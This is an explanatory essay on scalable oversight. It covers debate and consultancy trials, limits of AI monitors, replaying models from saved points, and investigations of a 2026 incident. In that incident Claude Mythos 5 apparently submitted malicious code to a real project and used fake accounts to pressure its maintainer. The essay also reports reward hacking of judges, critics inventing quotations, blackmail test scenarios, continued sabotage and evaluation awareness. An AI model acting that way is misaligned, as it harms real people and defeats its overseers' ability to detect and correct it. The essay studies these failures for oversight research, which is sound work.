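Debate did better when skilled people argued both sides. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges saw only the arguments and short quotations from the passage. They chose the right answer in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies. The debates were about two-thirds as long, so extra reading can't explain the difference. Judges said consultancies were considerably harder because they could not tell whether the consultant was lying.

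In 2024, Khan and colleagues had language models debate the same kind of question, with quotations that software checked against the passage. Human judges were 88 per cent accurate, compared with 60 per cent when they had only the question. Weaker language models were 76 per cent accurate as judges, compared with 48 per cent. Letting the judge question the debaters made no significant difference. Stronger models were more persuasive consultants, so judges agreed with them more often and were less accurate.

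Consultancy does poorly partly because judges are gullible. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the AI judge in one earlier comparison accepted the consultant's answer about 90 per cent of the time. If the consultant is wrong half the time, a judge who accepts its answer that often, whether or not it is right, will be correct only half the time. A follow-up by Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used a better-calibrated judge, and training the debaters to win still raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points.

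Hiding passages from the judge also makes debate look more useful than it might be elsewhere, because debaters can help just by quoting them. In 2024, Kenton and others at Google DeepMind tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic problems where weak AI judges could see everything. Debate still beat consultancy, but it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, conclude that some of the earlier gains came from finding evidence rather than checking it better. Finding evidence doesn't help an overseer who already has a model's whole output but can't follow it.

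### Human trials since 2025

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested judges who already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream scientific views on COVID-19 and half sceptics, and gave them claims from a set of 121. For three rounds, either two copies of GPT-4o argued against each other or one copy acted as a consultant. Judges could ask questions in both cases, and sessions averaged about 11 minutes.

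| | Sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Consultants moved many judges towards the right answer and many away from it. Truthful consultants persuaded judges who started out wrong in 75 per cent of sessions, while lying consultants persuaded judges who started out right in 51 per cent. The truth was more persuasive even though no opponent challenged the lies. But more judges started out right than wrong, so lying consultants had more judges to mislead.

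A three-round debate contains two advisers' arguments, so these judges also had more to read than they would have in a consultancy. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of having an opponent from the effect of having more text, though the shorter 2023 debates suggest the opponent matters more.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial with 507 participants. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote up to 600 words between them, which takes two or three minutes to read. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among people who read a debate, and went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent among people who questioned a consultant.

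These gains are probably smaller than they look. The debate group started below the 50 per cent that guessing would give, so it had more room to improve. The percentages also imply that there were only about 92 judges in that group and 80 in the consultancy group, too few to rule out chance as the reason for the nine-point difference in final accuracy. Two other groups read debates before discussing them, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was statistically significant.

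The discussions are a more direct test of extra time. After reading a debate, groups of two to four judges talked about it for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, so they probably spent longer talking than reading. Their accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after. No one in a group knew more about the subject than the others, and no one pointed out anything new.

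The judges' confidence could help an overseer decide where to spend more time. People who judged debates alone or before a group discussion gave the right answer 61.3 per cent of the time. Of the answers given with at least 75 per cent confidence, 74 per cent were right.

Time spent on research can raise confidence without improving judgement. In one experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants read long answers by GPT-4 and then looked for evidence online. Half also received guidance from GPT-4 on checking its answers. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. The participants knew the model was usually right, and people tend to favour evidence for what they already believe.

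An overseer in this position has to be quite good at telling right answers from wrong ones to improve on the model's accuracy. In the study's other experiment, 192 people discussed two-option questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right 75 per cent of the time. Someone who always agreed with it would have scored 75 per cent. A judge who overruled 45 per cent of its wrong answers and 15 per cent of its right ones would gain 0.25 × 45 = 11.25 points and lose 0.75 × 15 = 11.25 points, and so would also score 75 per cent. If the model were right 95 per cent of the time, the judge would have to overrule wrong answers at 19 times the rate of right ones to break even.

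Showing participants arguments for both answers helped when GPT-4 was wrong, but it gave no advantage overall.

### The critic's first message

If an opponent's criticism matters more than time, most of the benefit might come from the first objection. Elasky and colleagues tested this with AI judges. A strong model answered 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, and a second copy of it, the critic, agreed or disagreed with each answer and explained why. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, then judged whether the answer was right. The experimenters could check every answer automatically.

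Judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The table compares debate with consultancy, in which the first model defended its own answer. It also shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the answer for themselves, based on a review of the transcripts.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
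|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Removing everything after the critic's first message made no measurable difference. In the three pairs that gained from debate, judges who saw only the first message gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. Running two consultants instead of one, which doubled the computation spent on consultancy, did not close the gap on programming problems. So these judges gained from the criticism itself and hardly at all from a longer exchange. (The instructions mattered too. With a simpler prompt, the gain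 for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.)

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a plain-language account of the study by the same researchers, describes a problem about building a tree out of n connected points. A point's size counts itself and everything below it, and the program has to build a tree whose sizes add up to a given total. The proposed program accepted some totals that were impossible. A judge working alone approved it after checking that it worked on the examples supplied with the problem. The critic pointed out that the sizes must add up to at least 2n − 1. For three points the minimum is 5, so a total of 3 is impossible, and the judge could confirm this in a few steps.

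The judge in this example could have made the decisive check all along. Instead, it made checks that the program was bound to pass, and with more time it might have made more checks like these.

A good objection doesn't help if the judge doesn't check it. In another case, a program gave the wrong output when n was 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote out a table of checks in which the program handled 0 as a special case, but the program contained no such instruction. The judge then rejected the objection with high confidence.

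Both pairs that gained nothing had a critic no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better at this than the judge and the judge tests what the critic says. They caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

Their critics were also free to agree with a correct answer, which probably made the judge's job easier. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw the critic's opinion scored within three points of the critic. An overseer could get much of that benefit by trusting a more capable adviser, but only if the adviser is honest.

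### When the debaters are much stronger

Debate was less reliable for AI judges when one side always had to defend a false answer. Carro and colleagues repeated their trial with AI judges and the same Claude Opus 4.5 debaters. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though this drop may be due to chance. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

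Panels of seven judges were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, judges in the minority changed their answers 25 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the minority adopted the majority's answer 54 per cent of the time and accuracy fell. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent in panels of seven judges drawn from different models.

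In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, published in 2025, Engels, Baek and colleagues estimated how quickly oversight fails as the capability gap grows. They had models of different abilities play four games:

- **Mafia:** players try to identify hidden enemies through conversation.
- **Debate:** two models argue before a judge.
- **Backdoor Code:** one model tries to hide a malicious feature in a program and another tries to find it.
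- **Wargames:** an overseer tries to keep control of a stronger system in a simulated conflict.

They then calculated how often a chain of models would succeed if each one oversaw a somewhat stronger one, as in Christiano's amplification scheme. For a total gap of 400 Elo points, which would make the stronger player in a chess game a ten-to-one favourite, the chance of success was 51.7 per cent in Debate, 13.5 in Mafia, 10.0 in Backdoor Code and 9.4 in Wargames. It fell further for stronger systems.

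Engels and colleagues varied the players' ability, not their thinking time. In their model, a player's score in each game rises with general ability over a middle range and is flat above and below it. If extra time acts like extra ability, it would help an overseer in that range, but an overseer far below it would need a great deal of extra time before its results improved at all.

### Giving the judge less time to think

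In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) varied how much thinking a judge could do. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, using verdicts from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the reward. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to exploit its judge, for example by inserting remarks that imitated the judge's voice. Its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse.

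Over the course of training, the judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, even though the judge had not changed and nobody had shortened its thinking time. It increasingly repeated the model's steps. A larger budget might not have helped, since the judge was already leaving most of its budget unused.

Adding a critic largely prevented this. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and then held steady instead of declining. The peak was 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when the researchers used the true answers as the reward.

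The researchers next weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. With no opponent, the trained model exploited this judge even faster. A critique slowed the decline, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. With the rebuttal, training reached nearly the same accuracy as with the normal judge and a single critique. Debaters can therefore make up for some of the reasoning that a limited judge can't do.

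The rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge, which agrees with Elasky and colleagues' result. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, also found that adding a critic improved accuracy, but that making the critic better at winning added little.

The debaters' texts had to stay short. Without a length limit, critics wrote long critiques that persuaded the judge, and they soon won on almost every problem. A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this, but it also restricts what an honest critic can point out, because a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain. Even with the limit, critics facing the weakened judge bluffed and invented quotations.

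### Giving the judge more time to think

Other researchers have let judges reason for longer without adding an opponent. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 200 proofs twice, with about four times as much reasoning in one run as in the other. It agreed with the reference grades on 84 per cent of proofs in both runs, but the extra reasoning raised the cost from $7.07 to $28.61. More reasoning did help a weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B, whose agreement rose from 72 to 84 per cent. In *OSReward* (2026), a study of judges that assess AI agents using computers, extra thinking likewise improved weak judges' scores by a few points and the strongest judges' scores hardly at all.

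This pattern is mildly encouraging for weak overseers because they gain the most from extra time. It also suggests that extra time stops helping once a judge has done all the thinking it can.

How a judge spends its time can matter more than how much time it has. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), AI judges tried to tell complete clinical notes from notes with a fact missing. A large reasoning budget raised a judge's score from 0.570 to 0.670, while a procedure that listed the facts and checked them one at a time reached 0.786. With both a list of facts and the large budget, the first judge reached only 0.699. Having the list was not enough, because the judge also had to work through it. Someone rereading a note tends to check what is there, so they can easily overlook a missing fact.

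### How a few checks can mislead

An overseer might use extra time to check some of the debaters' claims. A small 2026 experiment tested this with invented worlds, so that judges could not already know the answers. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B each had a page-long description of a fictional continent and debated questions about it. The judge had not read the description but could ask another model whether the description supported a particular statement. That model answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

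| Checking questions allowed | Large judge (70B) | Small judge (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except those in the last row, which come from 39. The large judge's losses rose from 6 to 28 when it could ask one question, too large a change to attribute to chance. The small judge's rise with one question could easily be due to chance, but its rise with two questions probably isn't.

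The large judge's errors after checking usually came from a misleading answer about something the honest debater had said. In one debate, the judge asked whether the description stated that a group had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description stated that the group had paid but did not mention a dispute, so the answer was "no", which made the honest debater appear to have lied about a minor detail.

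The small judge usually made a different mistake. It asked about a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, learned that the claim was true, and concluded that the dishonest debater was right.

Confirming that one of a debater's statements is true should only slightly raise a judge's confidence that the debater is honest. Suppose that 95 per cent of an honest debater's factual statements are true, and 85 per cent of a dishonest debater's are, since it is easier to mislead by choosing facts than by inventing them. Confirming one statement should then multiply the odds that the debater is honest by 95/85, or about 1.12. A judge who was 81 per cent sure which side was honest, and then confirmed a statement by the other side, should still be about 80 per cent sure.

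A "no" from the checker should count for more than a "yes". The dishonest debater makes three times as many false statements, so a reliable "no" should divide the odds that the speaker is honest by three. But if the checker also rejects one true statement in ten, it will reject 14.5 per cent of the honest debater's statements and 23.5 per cent of the dishonest debater's, so a "no" should divide the odds by only about 1.6. A judge who treats every answer as decisive will therefore make worse decisions after checking one or two statements than after checking none.

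Asking many questions may solve the problem, because occasional misleading answers matter less among twenty. The experiment is only weak evidence of this. The large judge lost none of the 39 debates in the last row, but that could easily be luck, since it would have lost only about two at the 5.3 per cent failure rate it had with five questions. The judge's ability made a larger difference than checking. Without any questions, the large judge lost about a tenth as many debates as the small one.

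*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a stricter use of checks, in which a person accepts a claim only if it passes a series of them, each with a known limit on its chance of passing a false claim. If that limit is one half and the checks are independent, a false claim has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten. Extra time for more checks then reliably increases certainty, but someone has to design such checks first, and confirming a list of true but irrelevant facts would not limit the chance of accepting a false claim.

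### Knowing what to compare

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, measured how much AI monitors gain from knowing what to look for. The monitors read conversations in which an assistant gave a customer personal data, such as an address. The data was the customer's own in half of the conversations and another customer's in the rest. Xu scored monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks they blocked and the share of clean conversations they approved, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

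In the easiest version, the leaked value was the wrong type of information. For example, the assistant gave "O+", a blood type, as a delivery address. A 20-line program that checked whether the value belonged to the right category scored 100 per cent, while nine language models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 60.9 per cent.

Xu then added one sentence to the instructions, asking whether the value was of the right kind for that field. Among the seven models that took both tests, which used the same kind of conversation, this raised the average score from 58.9 to 83.8 per cent, closing 61 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. Xu also found no sign that more capable models did better without the hint, although nine models are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The remaining 16.2 points are unexplained and may partly reflect ability.

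In the hardest version, the two customers' values came from the same category and chance decided which belonged to whom. A single conversation then contains no sign of a leak. In general, no monitor that reads one conversation can exceed a balanced accuracy of

1/2 + TV/2

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different leaking and clean conversations look, from 0 if they look exactly alike to 1 if they never do. When TV is 0.5, the best possible score is 75 per cent. When it is 0, the best is 50 per cent, however clever the monitor is and however long it thinks.

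Monitors need more evidence to get past this limit. Xu gave them a second run of the same request in which only the other customer's data had changed. If the answer changed too, the first answer must have depended on that data. The table gives average scores with and without an explicit rule for comparing the two runs.

| What the monitor had | No rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 50.5% | 50.4% (imagining a second run) |
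| A real second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's true data | 68.2% | 100.0% |

When asked to imagine the second run, the models matched the real result only 1.2 per cent of the time, while picking at random from the four possible values would have matched it 25 per cent of the time. They mostly repeated the value they had already seen.

Even with a real second run, the monitors did poorly without the rule because they couldn't identify which difference mattered. The rule does not work equally well everywhere. When Xu used the same method to detect sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the average was 83.9 per cent, but individual models ranged from 50 to 100 per cent.

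Xu's benchmark had a flaw of this kind. Two leading AI models reviewed an early version and certified all 40 of its scenarios as impossible to judge from a single conversation. Xu then found, using a two-line statistical test, that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of the 28 pairs that could be compared this way. A monitor could have beaten chance by blocking large values. Correcting the flaw invalidated three of Xu's earlier findings, including one that reasoning made monitors worse.

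## Replaying a model's behaviour from a saved point

Xu's monitors did far better with a real second run than with an imagined one. An overseer who holds a model's weights can produce any number of real runs from any saved point. The researcher Carl Shulman argued in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, that such runs could expose even a model that hides its intentions.

### Asking a model what its copy would do

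Suppose a model behaves well only when it expects people to catch misbehaviour. It has to work out when misbehaviour would be safe and how to tell a real opportunity from a test, so that knowledge is somewhere in its network. Shulman proposes trying to get at this knowledge by asking the model whether it can think of any situation in which a copy of it would lie or plant a flaw in a program. The model might answer that the copy would first look for signs that the situation was staged. The overseers can then use tools that read and alter a network's internal activity to try to make a copy conclude that it has found no such signs, and watch what it does.

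Overseers can see whether a model's answer leads to a demonstration of bad behaviour, so they can also reward the answers that do. Training makes small changes to the model's weights and keeps those that lead to better ratings, so a model with hidden plans is under constant pressure to reveal them. Shulman calls this "a profound vulnerability", and one that no human conspiracy has had to handle.

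The overseers only have to recognise the outcome, so they don't need to match the model's ability. Shulman imagines an isolated computer on which a model tries to make a blue banana appear on the screen. If the banana appears, the model has beaten the security, even if nobody understands how.

Dwarkesh Patel wondered whether such training would produce better liars, as might happen to a person who got a shock whenever a lie detector went off. He also brought up spies on the Manhattan Project, who did useful science while passing on secrets. Shulman replied that lie detectors measure bodily signs that people can learn to control, and that nobody rewired a spy's brain each time he helped the project. He conceded that a model might hold back its abilities even while training rewarded it for using them, but thought this relatively unlikely.

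Worse, the training could create the behaviour it is meant to detect. If a model is rewarded when its copies misbehave on cue, it could learn to name a trigger and then act on it even if it has no hidden plans. This would look just like a confession to the overseers. The method also assumes that a model can predict what its copies will do, and the replays of real incidents described below give some reason to doubt that.

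If people could secure a delay, Shulman would use the time to divide the work among many instances of smaller models, each on a separate piece of the problem. Progress would be slower, but each instance would have less opportunity to prepare anything dangerous.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Honest mistakes are easier to study than hidden plans, because nobody disputes what the model was trying to do. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) used replays to test whether one model can find the step that caused another's failure. Their AI agents do back-office work for an imaginary online shop, such as calculating refunds or applying a product recall. The tasks contain traps, like an outdated policy or a second customer with the same name. When the agents finish, a program checks the shop's records to the cent.

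When an agent fails, a second model, the diagnoser, reads the whole record. It names one step and one action that the agent should have taken instead. The software restores the shop to its exact state before that step by carrying out every earlier action again and checking that each result matches the original byte for byte. It then performs the new action and lets the same agent continue alone. It does this five times, and another five times with the agent's original action as a control. The score is

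causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

The control is necessary because agents often recover by luck. When the software replayed an agent's own action from a random step, the agent then succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time without any diagnosis.

In one run of 44 steps, the agent failed because its email to a customer was incomplete. Seven diagnosers rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five when it sent the original. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund one step earlier, and the agent's success rate fell from three in five to zero. Both diagnoses might have looked reasonable to someone who only read them.

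The benchmark contains 62 failures, averaging 66 steps. Canale and Soulis chose failures that the agents tended to repeat when restarted. Thirteen leading models scored between 32.3 and 51.3 points as diagnosers, with Grok 4.7 at the top, but the differences were too small to establish a ranking. There were five failures that no model repaired.

Agreement between diagnosers was a poor guide to whether a repair worked. GPT-6 Astra would have ranked first if models had been scored on how often they picked the same step as the others, but it ranked eighth on causal repair. This is one advantage of replay over the panels of reviewers described earlier, where reviewers who make the same mistake appear to confirm each other.

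The study also tested extra thinking. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, scored 32.3 points with about 3,900 reasoning tokens per diagnosis and 47.4 with 12 times as many. The higher score is slightly above those of several much larger models, including GPT-6 Astra, which scored 42.9. GPT-6.1 Sol also used 12 times as many tokens at its highest setting as at its medium one, but its score rose only from 40.6 to 45.2, a gain that could be due to chance. As with the AI judges of mathematical proofs, the weaker model gained more.

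### Stopping a mistake before it happens

In the second half of the study, a supervisor watched each run without knowing how it would end. Before every irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could allow it or replace it, but could replace only one action per run. Canale and Soulis mixed in 25 successful runs to measure false alarms.

| Supervisor | Gain on failing runs (points) | False alarms on 25 successful runs | Tokens per check |
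|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 | 2 (8%) | 5,906 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 | 3 (12%) | 8,660 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 | 1 (4%) | 1,732 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 | 8 (32%) | 1,766 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 | 3 (12%) | 1,008 |

The two supervisors that thought longest before each decision did best, but five supervisors are too few to show that the thinking was the reason. One supervisor, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had also been one of the agents, and about two-thirds of the failing runs were its own. So a model can apparently catch many of the sort of mistakes it makes itself if a fresh copy of it thinks before each irreversible step.

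False alarms did almost no damage in the test, since the agent usually finished the task anyway. They would still be a nuisance in ordinary use, where fewer runs would probably be heading for failure than the 71 per cent in the test. If only 10 runs in 1,000 were heading for failure, Gemini 3.8 Flash would raise about 79 false alarms at its test rate. Canale and Soulis deduct 5 points for each interruption. With that deduction, and ignoring the slight effects on successful runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash would be worth using if at least 1 per cent of runs were failing, and GPT-6 Luna only if more than 5 per cent were.

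GPT-6.1 Sol was much better at explaining failures than at preventing them. On the same 62 failures, it scored 45.2 points when it read finished runs and 30.6 when it intervened live, a difference too large to attribute to chance. During live runs, it tended to intervene early and make the agent read a document or an order, after which the agent could repeat its mistake. In 40 per cent of the runs, it intervened before the step it blamed afterwards. The other three models tested both ways showed no clear difference.

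Rewinding lets an overseer use the easier of these two skills, because someone who can restore the agent can wait until the run has failed, find the bad step and go back to it. This was easy in the simulated shop, where software can restore every record. Outside a simulation, restoring a saved state doesn't take back a refund that has gone out or an email the customer has read. Most of the diagnosers were also more capable than the agents they diagnosed, so the results provide little evidence about overseers who are much less capable than the agent.

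### Resampling a chain of thought

The saved point can also fall in the middle of a model's reasoning. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues cut a written chain of reasoning just before a chosen sentence and let the model continue about 100 times. They judged that the sentence mattered if the final answers differed from those the model reached with the sentence kept in place. Because the model often restated the original sentence in other words, they used only replacements that differed in meaning for this comparison.

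One example is the question of how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each of its five digits corresponds to four binary ones, which suggests 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the answer is 19. The model starts towards 20 but corrects course when it decides to convert the number to decimal and check. The arithmetic that follows is fairly routine. Across many problems, the most influential sentences were usually those where the model made a plan, or expressed doubt and backtracked.

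*Thought Branches* (2025), by some of the same researchers, applied resampling to test scenarios in which an AI agent may blackmail someone. Resampling the sentences about self-preservation made little difference to how often the agents chose blackmail, even though the agents often mentioned it in their reasoning and it looked like the motive. Some other steps, especially statements of a plan, were hard to remove because the model wrote them again later. The researchers could see the full effect of such a step only by resampling until the idea stayed out.

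An overseer can count how often the outcome changes without any special insight, but needs a lot of computation to do it. Sampling 100 continuations from each sentence in a 100-sentence chain produces 10,000 in total. That is practical for one suspicious decision, but hardly for every decision a model makes.

### Comparing answers from separate runs

A less demanding check is to give separate copies of the model the same evidence and see whether they agree. Cross-examination in debate relies on the same idea, which helped in an investigation Anthropic published in September 2026. During earlier cybersecurity tests, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told there was no internet connection, but a set-up mistake had left one open.

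In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 individual results from that run without the task history. These copies were much more likely to conclude that a result came from a real system. They had the same weights and the same evidence, so the context must have contributed to the original's conclusion.

Questioning Mythos 5 directly gave less stable results. It was more willing to admit that it might have caused harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. An overseer who asked only once could have found it more or less willing to admit this, depending on what it had been told.

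Re-running an incident can also show that a reassuring outcome was a fluke. An internal Anthropic model broke into outside systems, then stopped when it identified them as real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the record of this incident, it usually continued the attack.

These methods led Anthropic to revise its explanation of the models' behaviour. In July, after reading what the models had written, the company reported that they seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, after replays and further analysis, it attributed the behaviour partly to biased reasoning and regretted making such strong claims about what the models believed. The extra weeks helped because the investigators used them to run experiments.

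However, copies can disagree without being dishonest. In Canale and Soulis's study, GPT-6 Luna diagnosed every failure twice and chose a different step 26 per cent of the time, though it had no reason to deceive. Agreement does not prove honesty either, because copies can miss the same things.

### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

The fullest set of replays concerns a cybersecurity challenge that the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, ran 122 times with several models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

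The maintainer refused, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. The Institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the usual cyber safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the instructions had also mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, and Mythos 5 tried permitted approaches before turning to the outside project.

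Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this run for the Institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers made such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code, edited it, and let the model carry on for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access supplied the responses, so nothing reached the real world.

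The researchers edited the summaries with up to 16 additions suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the model was on the real internet. They also asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test, starting from the same edited summaries. With about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions.

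The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. With this instruction, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs. It was evidently reading the summary and usually obeyed a plain instruction, but it didn't act on the facts that made the instruction necessary.

Nobody has established why, but Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was engaging in "motivated reasoning", favouring whatever conclusion let it finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, although human programmers use those assistants too. Mythos 5 made such errors more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability probably doesn't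 explain them.

They also suggest that Mythos 5's training may have taught it to give good answers about harm without teaching it to act on them during long, difficult tasks. The Institute does not have the information about the training needed to test this. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people.

The edits themselves might be part of the cause. *Thought Branches* found that text inserted by hand into a model's reasoning had weaker and less stable effects than text the model generated itself. But the instruction not to attack was also inserted by hand, and it worked most of the time.

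Six of the seven models in the replays, including Mythos 5, often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The questions were about harm rather than what a copy would do, so this is not a direct test of Shulman's proposal, but it does support his insistence on running the copy as well as questioning the model.

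### Anthropic's replays and the moment of intervention

Anthropic released its own study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day as the Institute's. It replayed the run from several points. Bot Mutiny reports the rates, and the table lists them beside the Institute's results.

| Replayed by | Starting point | What changed | Runs in which Mythos 5 attacked |
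|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early, before the attack | Nothing | 83% |
| Anthropic | Early, before the attack | Model's own earlier reasoning mentions possible harm to real people | 13% |
| Anthropic | Middle or late in the attack | Nothing | 98% |
| Anthropic | Middle or late in the attack | Record shows that the developers are real | 95% |
| UK AISI | Just before it submits the code | 16 additions about the real maintainer | All observed |
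| UK AISI | Just before it submits the code | The same additions and an instruction not to attack | 12% (3 of 25) |

Anthropic's tentative explanation is a kind of "momentum", in which a model that has started on a plan keeps going. Other tests by UK AISI are consistent with this. In them, Claude Mythos Preview never sabotaged safety research on its own initiative, but it continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of the older Claude Opus 4.6.

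The early edit may have worked because it came early, or because it changed what Mythos 5 took to be its own thoughts instead of adding a fact from outside. Telling these explanations apart requires a replay that makes the same edit at both points. An overseer who discovers a harmful plan under way would be wise to restore the model to a point before the plan began, because pausing it and correcting its facts seems to do very little.

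Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" and had not seen this kind of manipulation of real people in any earlier incident or internal test. It judged that the safeguards on its released models would have flagged the behaviour immediately. It also acknowledged that a replay may not match the original environment, and that in longer replays a Claude model had invented the tool responses. Nor, it acknowledged, could anyone check all the automatic classifications by hand.

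### How many runs are enough

A clean set of test runs shows only that a behaviour is not common. By the formula for repeated reviews, the chance of seeing a behaviour at least once in n independent runs, if it occurs once in 1,000, is 1 − 0.999^n. For this to reach 95 per cent,

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

so the overseer needs about 3,000 runs. For any rare behaviour the answer is roughly three divided by its rate, which means 3 million runs for something that happens once in a million.

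Running copies in parallel makes the first of these numbers manageable. Each run in Anthropic's September investigation took about 10 to 34 hours of work. One copy would need roughly 3 to 12 years to complete 3,000 such runs in turn, while 3,000 copies would finish in a day or two. Starting from a saved point just before the decision also shortens each run, but this only works for situations that someone thought to save. Studies of AI control, the field concerned with using a model safely even if it is working against people, have also found that repeated sampling helps monitors.

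The formula holds only if the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. Suppose it misbehaves in one in 1,000 of the runs where it does not suspect a test, and never in the others. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of test runs, it will misbehave in one in 25,000 of them, and the overseer will need about 75,000 runs for the same 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour. If it suspects a test in every test run, no number of runs will show the behaviour.

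The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported in December 2026 that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This suspicion, called evaluation awareness, can make a model look safer than it is. The calculation above uses this figure, so it is pessimistic if the model acts only on a firm belief that it is being evaluated, since considering the possibility is weaker than believing it.

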